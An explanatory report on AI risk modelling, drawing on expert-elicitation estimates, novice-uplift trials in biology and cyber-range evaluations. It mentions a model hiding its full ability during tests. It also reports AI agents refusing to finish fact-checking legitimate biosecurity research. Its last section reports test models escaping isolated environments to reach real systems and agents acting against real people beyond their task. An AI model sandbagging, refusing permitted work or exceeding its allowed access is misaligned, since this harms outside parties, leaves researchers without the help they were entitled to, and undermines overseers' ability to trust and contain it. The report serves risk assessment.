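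A Bayesian network can represent such links in a diagram where each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of influences. SaferAI uses simple networks to combine its estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a bigger role for them in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Their network would combine evidence about attackers, AI systems and defences to estimate whether a threat had crossed a stated limit, rather than follow one attack in detail. They illustrate the idea with phishing, breaking general concerns about AI into measurable variables, but don't propose a definitive limit.

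The networks also provide a rule for learning from new tests. Return to the invented attack, and suppose that assessors see a 20% chance that a new model has an ability that would raise step B from 0.1 to 0.4. The average for step B is then 0.16, and the expected damage is $3.2 million a year. The model now passes a test that 90% of models with the ability would pass, but only 10% of those without it. The chance that it has the ability rises to

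(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

The probability of step B rises to about 0.31 and the expected damage to about $6.2 million. The test result has nearly doubled the estimated risk, although every step was already possible and none has become certain. An assessor who held either of the other two positions would have no way to express this increase.

Networks quickly become hard to fill in as they grow. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with ten such influences needs them for 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are hard to apply to a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

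### Where $68 billion of extra harm comes from

Companies word their thresholds so differently that it is hard to tell which is stricter. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate the cyber thresholds into dollars with a version of the same formula. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cyber attacks. Of this, $49.65 billion would come from common, high-volume attacks such as phishing and widely available malware, and about $18.25 billion from the three more skilled tiers of attackers, up to state-level intruders.

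Anterola and colleagues call the dominance of common attacks in these figures a modelling choice, not an independent finding. They started with an outside estimate that cyber attacks cost the world $500 billion a year without AI, and divided it among ten kinds of attack. They then chose how much AI would increase the number of attacks of each kind and, for the three least skilled of the five attacker tiers, also how often the attacks would succeed. The split in the results largely reflects the split they started with, so it provides little independent evidence that an evaluator who tests only for elite hacking is looking at the smaller part of the problem.

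The total also depends on the $500 billion estimate, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every result scales in proportion to it, so this uncertainty alone means the total could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The model holds the damage per successful attack constant and leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders, although Anterola and colleagues believe that defensive AI is most mature against the common attacks. If defensive AI prevented half of the extra harm from those attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

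For these reasons they make only one strong claim from the figures, that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. They point out that this would hold even if defenders cancelled out all the extra harm from common attacks, because the skilled tiers alone would still add about $3.7 billion at the bottom of the baseline range. But these checks don't vary the assumed effect of AI, which comes from the researchers' own judgement. With the low baseline and no help from defensive AI, the claim would fail if they had overestimated that effect by a factor of about 14. That is a wide margin, though SaferAI's human and simulated experts disagreed by more than a factor of 10 about a single scenario.

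Anterola and colleagues recommend that developers strengthen safeguards once a model can complete an entire simulated attack on a company network in a measurable share of trials. This trigger is a capability test, although it covers a whole chain of steps, and it doesn't depend on the dollar figures. The estimates show why the test matters and how much restricted access would have to achieve. When Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biology, they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold.

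They also dropped one of SaferAI's two benchmarks because the best models already solved about 93% of it. On that benchmark, real models had nearly matched the hypothetical model in SaferAI's study within nine months.

### Guesses, gaps and the final figure

Critics of these models can fairly say that the experts are guessing. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the group should normally be less certain and give a wider range. Some of the nine did this consistently and others hardly at all, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they had overlooked the earlier number. The experts disagreed most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical model became more capable, so the estimates are weakest for the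 most capable models, which assessors most need to judge.

SaferAI replies that other high-risk industries, including nuclear power, also rely on expert judgement, and that writing down numbers lets people see exactly where they disagree. Two assessors can both call an AI model's help "significant" without noticing that one means 10% and the other means tenfold. It is also easier to see when a numerical forecast is wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and yearly damage doesn't rise, somebody has to re-examine the model. This is a good answer to people who prefer verbal ratings, since those rest on the same guesses, but it doesn't make the total accurate.

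Simulated experts raise a further difficulty because they are language models estimating the danger from language models. If evaluators fail to bring out a model's full ability in capability tests, or the model hides it, every factor that depends on its scores will be too low. SaferAI expects that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter in a network that included it.

Leaving a scenario off the list has the same effect on the total as giving it a risk of zero. SaferAI holds that new kinds of attack will probably account for only a small share of the risk over the next twelve months. That is reasonable for everyday cybercrime, where most of next year's attacks will resemble last year's, but much less reassuring for a catastrophe that has never happened. A new kind of attack also has no past number of attackers to use as a baseline, so experts would have to make up an absolute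 number instead of estimating an increase.

SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues for asking experts about each step because each question requires them to weigh fewer considerations, and because the breakdown shows which steps contribute most to the risk. Assessors could instead describe the model to experts and ask for the expected annual damage. The experts might then account for things the formula leaves out, such as more criminals taking up a profitable attack or companies spending more on defence as their losses mount. The paper acknowledges that breaking a scenario into steps will miss some routes an expert would have allowed for, and that experts who imagine different routes may give inconsistent answers.

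SaferAI hasn't published a direct comparison of the two approaches, so it is unclear which gives the more accurate total. A single figure is enough for someone who only wants to know how worried to be, but it does little to help a developer decide which step to make harder or a critic understand why the figure is so high.

### What 22 experts could not settle

Jackson and colleagues based their report on open problems partly on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants didn't settle which method, such as fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks, suits which kind of AI risk. They also disagreed about how much detail to include. Adding parameters quickly makes a model more complicated, since five parameters have ten possible links between pairs and ten parameters have 45. Many participants doubted that the data could support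 such models, and a detailed model built on poor data can look more accurate than it is. Some were wary of simulated experts, but there was strong interest in testing them because human experts are scarce and expensive.

The hardest problem was validating the models. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can still check parts of a model. For example, they might predict how much an AI system will help novices with one harmless task, then run an uplift study to test the prediction. But a model could pass many such checks and still be wrong about the overall risk.

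The participants came closer to agreement on using several risk models rather than seeking a single best one. Two risk models may give very different figures for annual damage but still rank the same three defences in the same order, which is enough for deciding what to fund. Deciding whether an AI model is safe to release needs more than a ranking. Many current estimates may be lower bounds because they cover only some of the possible scenarios, and a low lower bound is not evidence of safety.

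They also couldn't agree on how often to update the models, though most thought new evidence, rather than a fixed date, should prompt a revision. They suggested recording the assumptions and evidence behind each number, and the level of confidence in it, so that when a more capable AI system comes out, somebody can check which numbers no longer hold.

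## Evidence from biology: whether missing laboratory skill holds as a barrier

Assessors who call a biological pathway incomplete often have laboratory work in mind. A model can write instructions, but whoever follows them still needs laboratory skill, materials and somewhere to work. If these requirements reliably stop people, a model's expert-level test score is little evidence of potential harm. If they stop only most people, an assessor needs to know how many succeed and whether a model changes that number. Researchers have begun to measure both.

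### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The argument that laboratory skill is a bottleneck rests on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues that people learn laboratory skills, including muscle memory and a sense of how things should look and feel, through hands-on mentorship, not reading. Even a model trained on everything ever written can't pass on what nobody wrote down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with inexperienced staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise says that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

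Materials and facilities are a separate obstacle, because better instructions don't supply a laboratory. The dispute over tacit knowledge is about whether written instructions can replace laboratory skill.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), two researchers at the think tank RAND, believe that assessors have overrated this barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they warn that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They listed what makes difficult technical projects succeed, based on past cases, and argue that language models can describe these elements in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding test case, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

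Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object to the term "tacit knowledge" in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* because it lumps together abilities with little in common. Some are physical skills, some are judgements that experts could explain but seldom do, and some belong to a team more than to any one person. They argue that people pick up the routine skills fairly quickly, and point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, since it often takes years and a good mentor to develop. But they add that some of it may be unnecessary for a dangerous outcome, and a skill that the pathway doesn't require isn't a bottleneck, even if it is very hard to acquire.

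The best reply is that neither argument shows a novice doing the work. Brent and McKelvey judged the models' instructions, not anyone's attempt to follow them. The graduates in the SecureBio figure learned over several years in teaching laboratories, with people to correct them, and an isolated novice has none of this. Learning each skill separately may also not be enough, because someone with an 80% chance of completing each of five steps has only a 33% chance of completing all five.

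That reply shows only that descriptions of skills can't establish how high the barrier is, not that it is high. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, emphasizes what a person can do in a laboratory, including the small decisions that published methods leave out. Finding that out requires an experiment with people.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

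*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, mainly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

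Participants could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, over 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, then worked alone. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

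Three of the five tasks made up a core sequence, chosen to model a longer piece of work that could have dangerous uses. The main question, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people in each group would complete all three, and hardly anyone did.

| Share completing the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
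| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (P = 0.759) in a one-sided test, which checks only for an advantage from AI. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time. The trial therefore provides no evidence of an advantage on the main measure, though this doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that AI doesn't help.

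The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three developers belong, helped fund the trial and had one representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design. Registering the main question in advance and hiding group assignments from the assessors also made it harder for anyone to steer the result.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the result is fragile. If three more members of the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 9.1%, nearly 40% above the internet group's 6.6% instead of about a fifth below it. Hong and colleagues put the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With the internet group at 6.6%, that interval corresponds to an AI group rate from under 2% to about 17%, so the data are compatible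 with AI having been a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

The researchers also calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, raising the rate from about 7% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. A null result from such a trial can't establish that the models gave no meaningful help.

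The result does count against the larger effects that people expected. The planners had assumed that about 40% of the AI group would finish, which is far outside the range consistent with the data. More than nine in ten novices failed even though they had models from mid-2025, a laboratory and eight weeks.

A lack of laboratory skill didn't stop the five people who finished without AI, so it behaved like a step with a low probability of success, which is how the third position would treat it. An assessor still couldn't use 6.6% in a risk model as the chance that a novice succeeds, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or carried out a complete project on their own.

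Because they learned so little from the main measure, the researchers ran an unplanned analysis that pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model, accounting for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. The model estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests that AI helps modestly. But the researchers chose this analysis after completion rates turned out low, and the interval still includes no effect and some harm.

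The same model doesn't support raising 1.4 to the third power to get about 2.7 for a sequence of three tasks. Its estimate for the actual core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The 1.4 figure is a prediction for a new, typical task, and the help people received varied from one task to another.

Partial progress favoured the AI group more clearly. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 monitored steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. A few people who made a good start could therefore put their group ahead at many steps. A model that treated each task as an ordered series of stages gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. So AI probably helped novices advance,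 even though it didn't measurably help them finish.

Hong and colleagues give a reason to count this result, which is that someone who gets further before running out of time may be more likely to finish with a few more weeks, and a real attacker might have them. An assessor who tracks only complete pathways would discard the result, since partial progress causes no harm.

### Hands, videos and confidence

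One of the core tasks bears on the dispute over tacit knowledge. The researchers expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55.3% of the internet group and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% of the AI group succeeded against 62.5% of the internet group, and the AI group also finished about six days sooner. Jia and colleagues seem to be right that critics exaggerate the barrier for this task, but the low completion rate for the whole sequence shows that they aren't right for every task.

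Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey tacit skills better than text. If novices can learn part of a supposedly unteachable skill from videos, the barrier was already lower for everyone with an internet connection than the bottleneck argument assumes. But in that case the model didn't lower the barrier, so its marginal risk is smaller.

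Over the weeks, the novices who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier users did no better on the task the researchers checked, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. Hong and colleagues think the models may have had little to offer and the participants may not have known how to get useful help from them. They also advise against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because newer models, added tools and more practised users could all change it.

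### Bad plans or unskilled hands

The AI group did worse than the internet group at only one of the 22 monitored steps, completing a task that begins with planning on a computer. Participants had to make two choices correctly before any practical work could succeed, and according to the original coding, they did this well. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested supplies for the task, 56 requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete it, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the practical work.

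Researchers at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the records and found that many people coded as correct had requested several options, only some of which were right (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026). The laboratory notebooks showed what each person had actually used in their last attempt. Based on those entries, 27 of the 60 got the first choice wrong and four more got the second wrong, which left 29 whose plan could have worked.

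| Of 60 people in the AI group | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | 4 | 31 |
| Right plan, but failed in practice | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with the right plan | 21% | 41% |

Practical work accounted for 44 of the 48 failures (92%) under the original coding, but 17 (35%) under the new one. Rodriguez and colleagues also read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same thing on this task, and reported that people with AI made their first requests sooner than the internet group but were right about equally often.

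Which of these caused the failures matters a great deal to a risk assessment, because a new model may give better advice but won't improve a person's manual skill. If most novices fail for lack of practice, an assessor can expect the barrier to remain after the next release. If most fail because the model misled them, the barrier is partly a weakness in the model that the developer is already trying to fix, and it may disappear without anyone becoming more skilled.

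Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that future studies could find greater uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but it is based on comparing models' answers, and nobody has yet shown that novices with the newer models do better in the laboratory.

If all 60 people had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The true number would probably have been lower, because the people who planned well may also have been more careful workers. Any risk model built from separate probabilities has this problem of linked steps. Rodriguez and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the people with wrong plans would have failed anyway, and they describe 41% as the highest the success rate could be.

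Another weakness of the recoding is that it relies on each person's last attempt, so somebody who started with the right plan, failed in practice and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure. Practical skill also remains an obstacle on the new figures, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still didn't succeed. The reanalysis makes the barrier of laboratory skill look lower and less permanent on this task, but it covers only one of the five tasks.

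### Larger gains on a computer

Studies without laboratory work have reported much more uplift, though the earliest didn't. In 2024 RAND had 12 teams spend 80 hours each planning a biological attack, some with AI and some with only the internet. *Bioweapons*, a research summary, reports no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. With so few teams, only a very large difference would have been detectable. The Cohere-led review drew its cautious conclusion from studies of that period.

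By late 2025, the evidence on written plans had changed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, and a score below five means that at least one essential part is missing. It tested selected protocols in a real laboratory to check that the scale was sound. In this study, which is the one CSIS cites, people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

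The odds ratio of 4.7 in favour of AI may make the effect sound larger than it is. If, for example, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would put the AI group at 54%, which is 2.7 times the success rate. The interval is still well clear of no effect, which is not true of any of the main results from Active Site.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of work. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" describes knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. Novices worked through eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between having AI and having only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds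 and could program, mostly did one task each under one condition.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI also answered four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores don't measure the best an expert could do.

A large ratio can also come from a low baseline. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, gives accuracy rates of about 5% without AI and 17% with it. These figures are rounded, and their ratio is about 3.4 rather than 4.16. If they are roughly right, novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. Participants knew whether they had AI, a few of them found some of the questions online, and new models became available partway through.

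The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. This fits Active Site's finding that heavier use didn't bring more success. In both studies the user was partly what limited the results, because a novice may not know what to ask or which answer to believe. Uplift could therefore rise as people get better at using models, or as models need less guidance, without any change in a model's test scores.

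The computer studies and the laboratory trial measured different things, so their results are compatible. A model can greatly improve someone's answers while the practical work still stops most people. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial complicates this explanation, because it found that the planning went wrong too. However, participants made their planning choices during a long project with many other demands, and a novice in that position may get less from a model than someone answering a single well-posed question.

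UK AISI has evidence that may point towards greater uplift in practical work. In December 2025, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the Institute's statement that, in its internal studies, novices with access to AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", which involve physical experiments. The statement alone doesn't show how many succeeded, or how many would have with only the internet. In the Active Site trial, four novices with AI succeeded at a hard sequence, but so did five without it. UK AISI said at the time that it aimed to publish more of this research.

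### From a test score to an estimate of risk

Each study measured something a little nearer to harm than a model's test score, and the apparent benefit of AI shrank along the way.

| What the researchers measured | Difference with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate | Zhang and colleagues |
| Writing a feasible protocol | 4.7 times the odds | UK AISI |
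| Success at a typical laboratory task | About 1.4 times the rate, possibly none | Hong and colleagues |
| Completing the core sequence | No significant difference | Hong and colleagues |

The figures come from different people, models and tasks, so the table doesn't measure how much uplift shrinks at each step toward harm. It does suggest that an assessor shouldn't assume one row's multiplier applies to the next. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers in this field, focusing on what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk. Even the last row is some distance from such an estimate, because its participants didn't intend harm, didn't have to search for materials and faced no one trying to stop them.

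When Turner used AI agents to check the review's facts and figures, nearly every model eventually refused to continue because of the subject, so Turner finished the checking by hand. This is a single anecdote, but it shows safeguards getting in the way of biosecurity research, which is one of the problems that supporters of the pathway test complain about.

Another problem with benchmarks is that models outgrow them. Epoch AI, a research group, examined how eight AI developers assessed biological risk and found that models had rapidly reached near-top scores on all the publicly described benchmarks the developers used. Once every new model scores near the top, assessors can't use the scores to tell a somewhat useful model from a very useful one. Even the benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skill left out many of the complications of real work.

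The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Many tasks could no longer distinguish between models, but a harder group still could. Recent progress was concentrated in that harder group, whose tasks in theory bear on real-world risk. This is a reason to keep measuring capability even after the laboratory trial, since the remaining differences between models are in the areas that assessors worry about most.

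In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. A headline such as "AI doesn't help novices in the lab" goes beyond what Active Site measured, and "AI makes novices four times more dangerous" goes beyond what the computer study measured.

Better evidence takes time. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors explains that the project began because OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of specialists on troubleshooting questions in their own areas, and nobody knew whether a novice could use that ability to get practical results. The author calls for more in-depth studies but notes that they often don't fit commercial release schedules. Participants in the trial finished in August 2025, the results came out in February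 2026, and the reanalysis followed in November.

Developers have had to decide on safeguards without waiting for such results. Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic's own trials had found notable uplift for novices planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The Active Site trial, in which Opus 4 was one of the available models, later found no significant difference. That result is too weak to show that the safeguards were unnecessary, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds and provides no evidence about users with more training.

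### When the user already has the skill

All this evidence concerns novices. A trained biologist already has the laboratory skills that the Active Site participants spent eight weeks trying to learn, so the biologist starts further along the pathway and is missing different steps.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on people who had misused its models, says that in the company's tests, 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Their safeguards therefore mainly aimed to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Newer models can help with more complex work, so Anthropic can no longer rely on a user's lack of skill to offset the model's ability.

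The report included five biological cases. KEYT, an American television station, notes that Anthropic described the people involved as "working scientists". The company acknowledged that it couldn't be certain whether they intended harm or were doing legitimate research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz as saying that nobody could determine from the cases whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. The cases are therefore poor evidence that anyone was preparing an attack, but they show that people with laboratory training use these models for sensitive work. An assessment that covers only novices leaves these people out.

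It is less clear how much more a trained person gains. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why AI has helped trained researchers elsewhere but helped their own participants so little. In their trial, prior experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped on the one task where they checked for this. But nearly all the participants had very little experience, so this was a weak test of the idea.

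Training could matter even if AI improved everyone's planning equally. In a hypothetical two-step task, a model raises every user's chance of completing step A from 40% to 80%. A novice has a 5% chance of completing step B, while a trained person has an 80% chance.

| User | Both steps without the model | Both steps with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 4% | 2 percentage points |
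| Trained person | 32% | 64% | 32 percentage points |

The model doubles the chance of success in both rows, but the absolute increase is 16 times larger for the trained person. Which group adds more to the total risk depends on how many people in each would try, and nobody has reliable figures for either group. Novices would account for more of the expected increase if more than 16 of them tried for every trained person who did.

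An assessor who writes "laboratory skill is missing" therefore has to say who lacks it. For a novice using a model from mid-2025, the claim has some experimental support, though the evidence is thin and models have since improved. The claim was never true of trained people, and the Active Site trial can't show how much a model would help them because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice.

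## Evidence from cyber: what happens when AI takes over more steps

In the Active Site trial, a novice had to carry out the model's advice by hand. Nearly every step of a cyberattack happens on a computer, so a model can often carry out the steps itself. Cybersecurity therefore shows most clearly what happens to a pathway as AI takes over more of its steps.

### The cyberattack chain

Defenders often describe an attack as a chain of seven stages, a scheme that comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin:

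1. *Reconnaissance*: the attacker learns about the target.
2. *Weaponization*: the attacker prepares the means of attack.
3. *Delivery*: the attacker gets it to the target.
4. *Exploitation*: the attacker uses a weakness to get in.
5. *Installation*: the attacker secures a lasting presence.
6. *Command and control*: the attacker directs the captured machines from outside.
7. *Actions on objectives*: the attacker does what the attack was for, such as stealing data.

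The chain is simpler than an attack graph because it shows only one route. Evaluators can still use it to sort evidence about which stages a model makes easier.

### What each stage costs

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used the attack chain to decide which skills Google DeepMind should test. They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts, in over 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. An attempt counts even if the model's answer was useless, so the figure measures attackers' interest, not damage. The researchers used these records and a large collection of past incidents to choose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and denial of service, favouring attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

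To find the bottlenecks, the researchers combined incident data with a survey of ten Google specialists in offensive security. The survey covered thirteen damaging attacks since 2010. Each specialist estimated, for two of the attacks, how many days of work and how much money each stage would require from a typical Google security expert working without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

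They measured cost because they think the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a "cost collapse", in which stages that used to need a lot of money, time or skill come to need little. A yes-or-no test of whether a pathway is complete would miss most of this, because all thirteen attacks happened and so each pathway was already complete for somebody. AI could change how many other people have enough money, time and skill to complete one.

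Suppose a cyberattack has five stages, and AI cuts the cost of stages A and B by 80% but doesn't help with the other three.

| Stage | Cost without AI | Share of total | Cost with AI | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 50% | $10,000 | 28% |
| B | $30,000 | 30% | $6,000 | 17% |
| C | $12,000 | 12% | $12,000 | 33% |
| D | $5,000 | 5% | $5,000 | 14% |
| E | $3,000 | 3% | $3,000 | 8% |
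| Total | $100,000 | | $36,000 | |

If the attacker expects the attack to bring in $50,000, they go from a $50,000 loss to a $14,000 profit, even though every stage was already possible. A model that made stages D and E free would have lowered the total cost only to $92,000.

The table also shows a weakness in the 10% rule. Stage D becomes a bottleneck although its cost hasn't changed, because the total has fallen. In a chain of seven stages, the most expensive one must account for at least a seventh of the total, or about 14%. Every such attack therefore has a bottleneck by this rule, however low its total cost, so an assessor told that "a bottleneck remains" still needs to ask what the whole attack costs.

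The cost estimates are rough. The specialists estimated the cost of copying an attack already described to them stage by stage, which is presumably cheaper than inventing one. A single case could also distort the averages. When the researchers left out one espionage campaign, the average cost of one stage fell from $525,000 to $16,500 across the attacks where that stage was a bottleneck.

### From 11 challenges in 50 to a hardened network

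Rodriguez and colleagues planned to score models by how far they lowered these costs, but the results they published for a model mostly showed whether it succeeded or failed. They gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges and allowed it at most 30 commands for each. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It often made simple mistakes in its commands or kept trying small variations on a generic plan. The researchers judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

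That was a reasonable verdict on a model from early 2025, but it is now out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. In November, METR put the doubling time for a set of largely software tasks at about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

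These differences become large over a year. Doubling every eight months means growing nearly threefold in a year, every 4.7 months nearly sixfold, and every 3.6 months about tenfold. But the figures for the strongest models are the least certain, because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. The newest models solved nearly all of them even though AISI had capped how much text they could process, so the test could show that these models were better but not by how much.

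AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A later version of the same model completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten it completed a second range that no model had finished before. An assessment can therefore go out of date without the developer announcing a new model.

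The next ranges were harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a range with stronger security controls and no route that its designers had planted. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical time and cost of a run.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
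| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models would get the same pass-or-fail score, but the newer one did the job in 64% less time and for 61% less money. Google DeepMind's framework is meant to detect this kind of change.

AISI listed many of the result's limits. It had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small, one of its standard protections was off, and nobody was responding to alarms. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, AISI thought that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a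 lot longer".

### Tests that reached real systems

Evaluators run these tests on simulated networks to avoid harming outside systems. In 2026, that isolation failed several times. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the models that broke into Hugging Face had been taking an internal cybersecurity test in an environment it had meant to isolate. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, and that most of the cases involved nothing sophisticated.

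During a cyber test, AISI's own agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task, though only a small number of runs went wrong. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to match what an attacker would have, so its mistake was in predicting how they would use it.

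An isolated test is different because the evaluator relies on there being no path out of the test environment. This is the same reachability judgement a network administrator makes about a flaw on a disconnected machine, and in OpenAI's case it was wrong.

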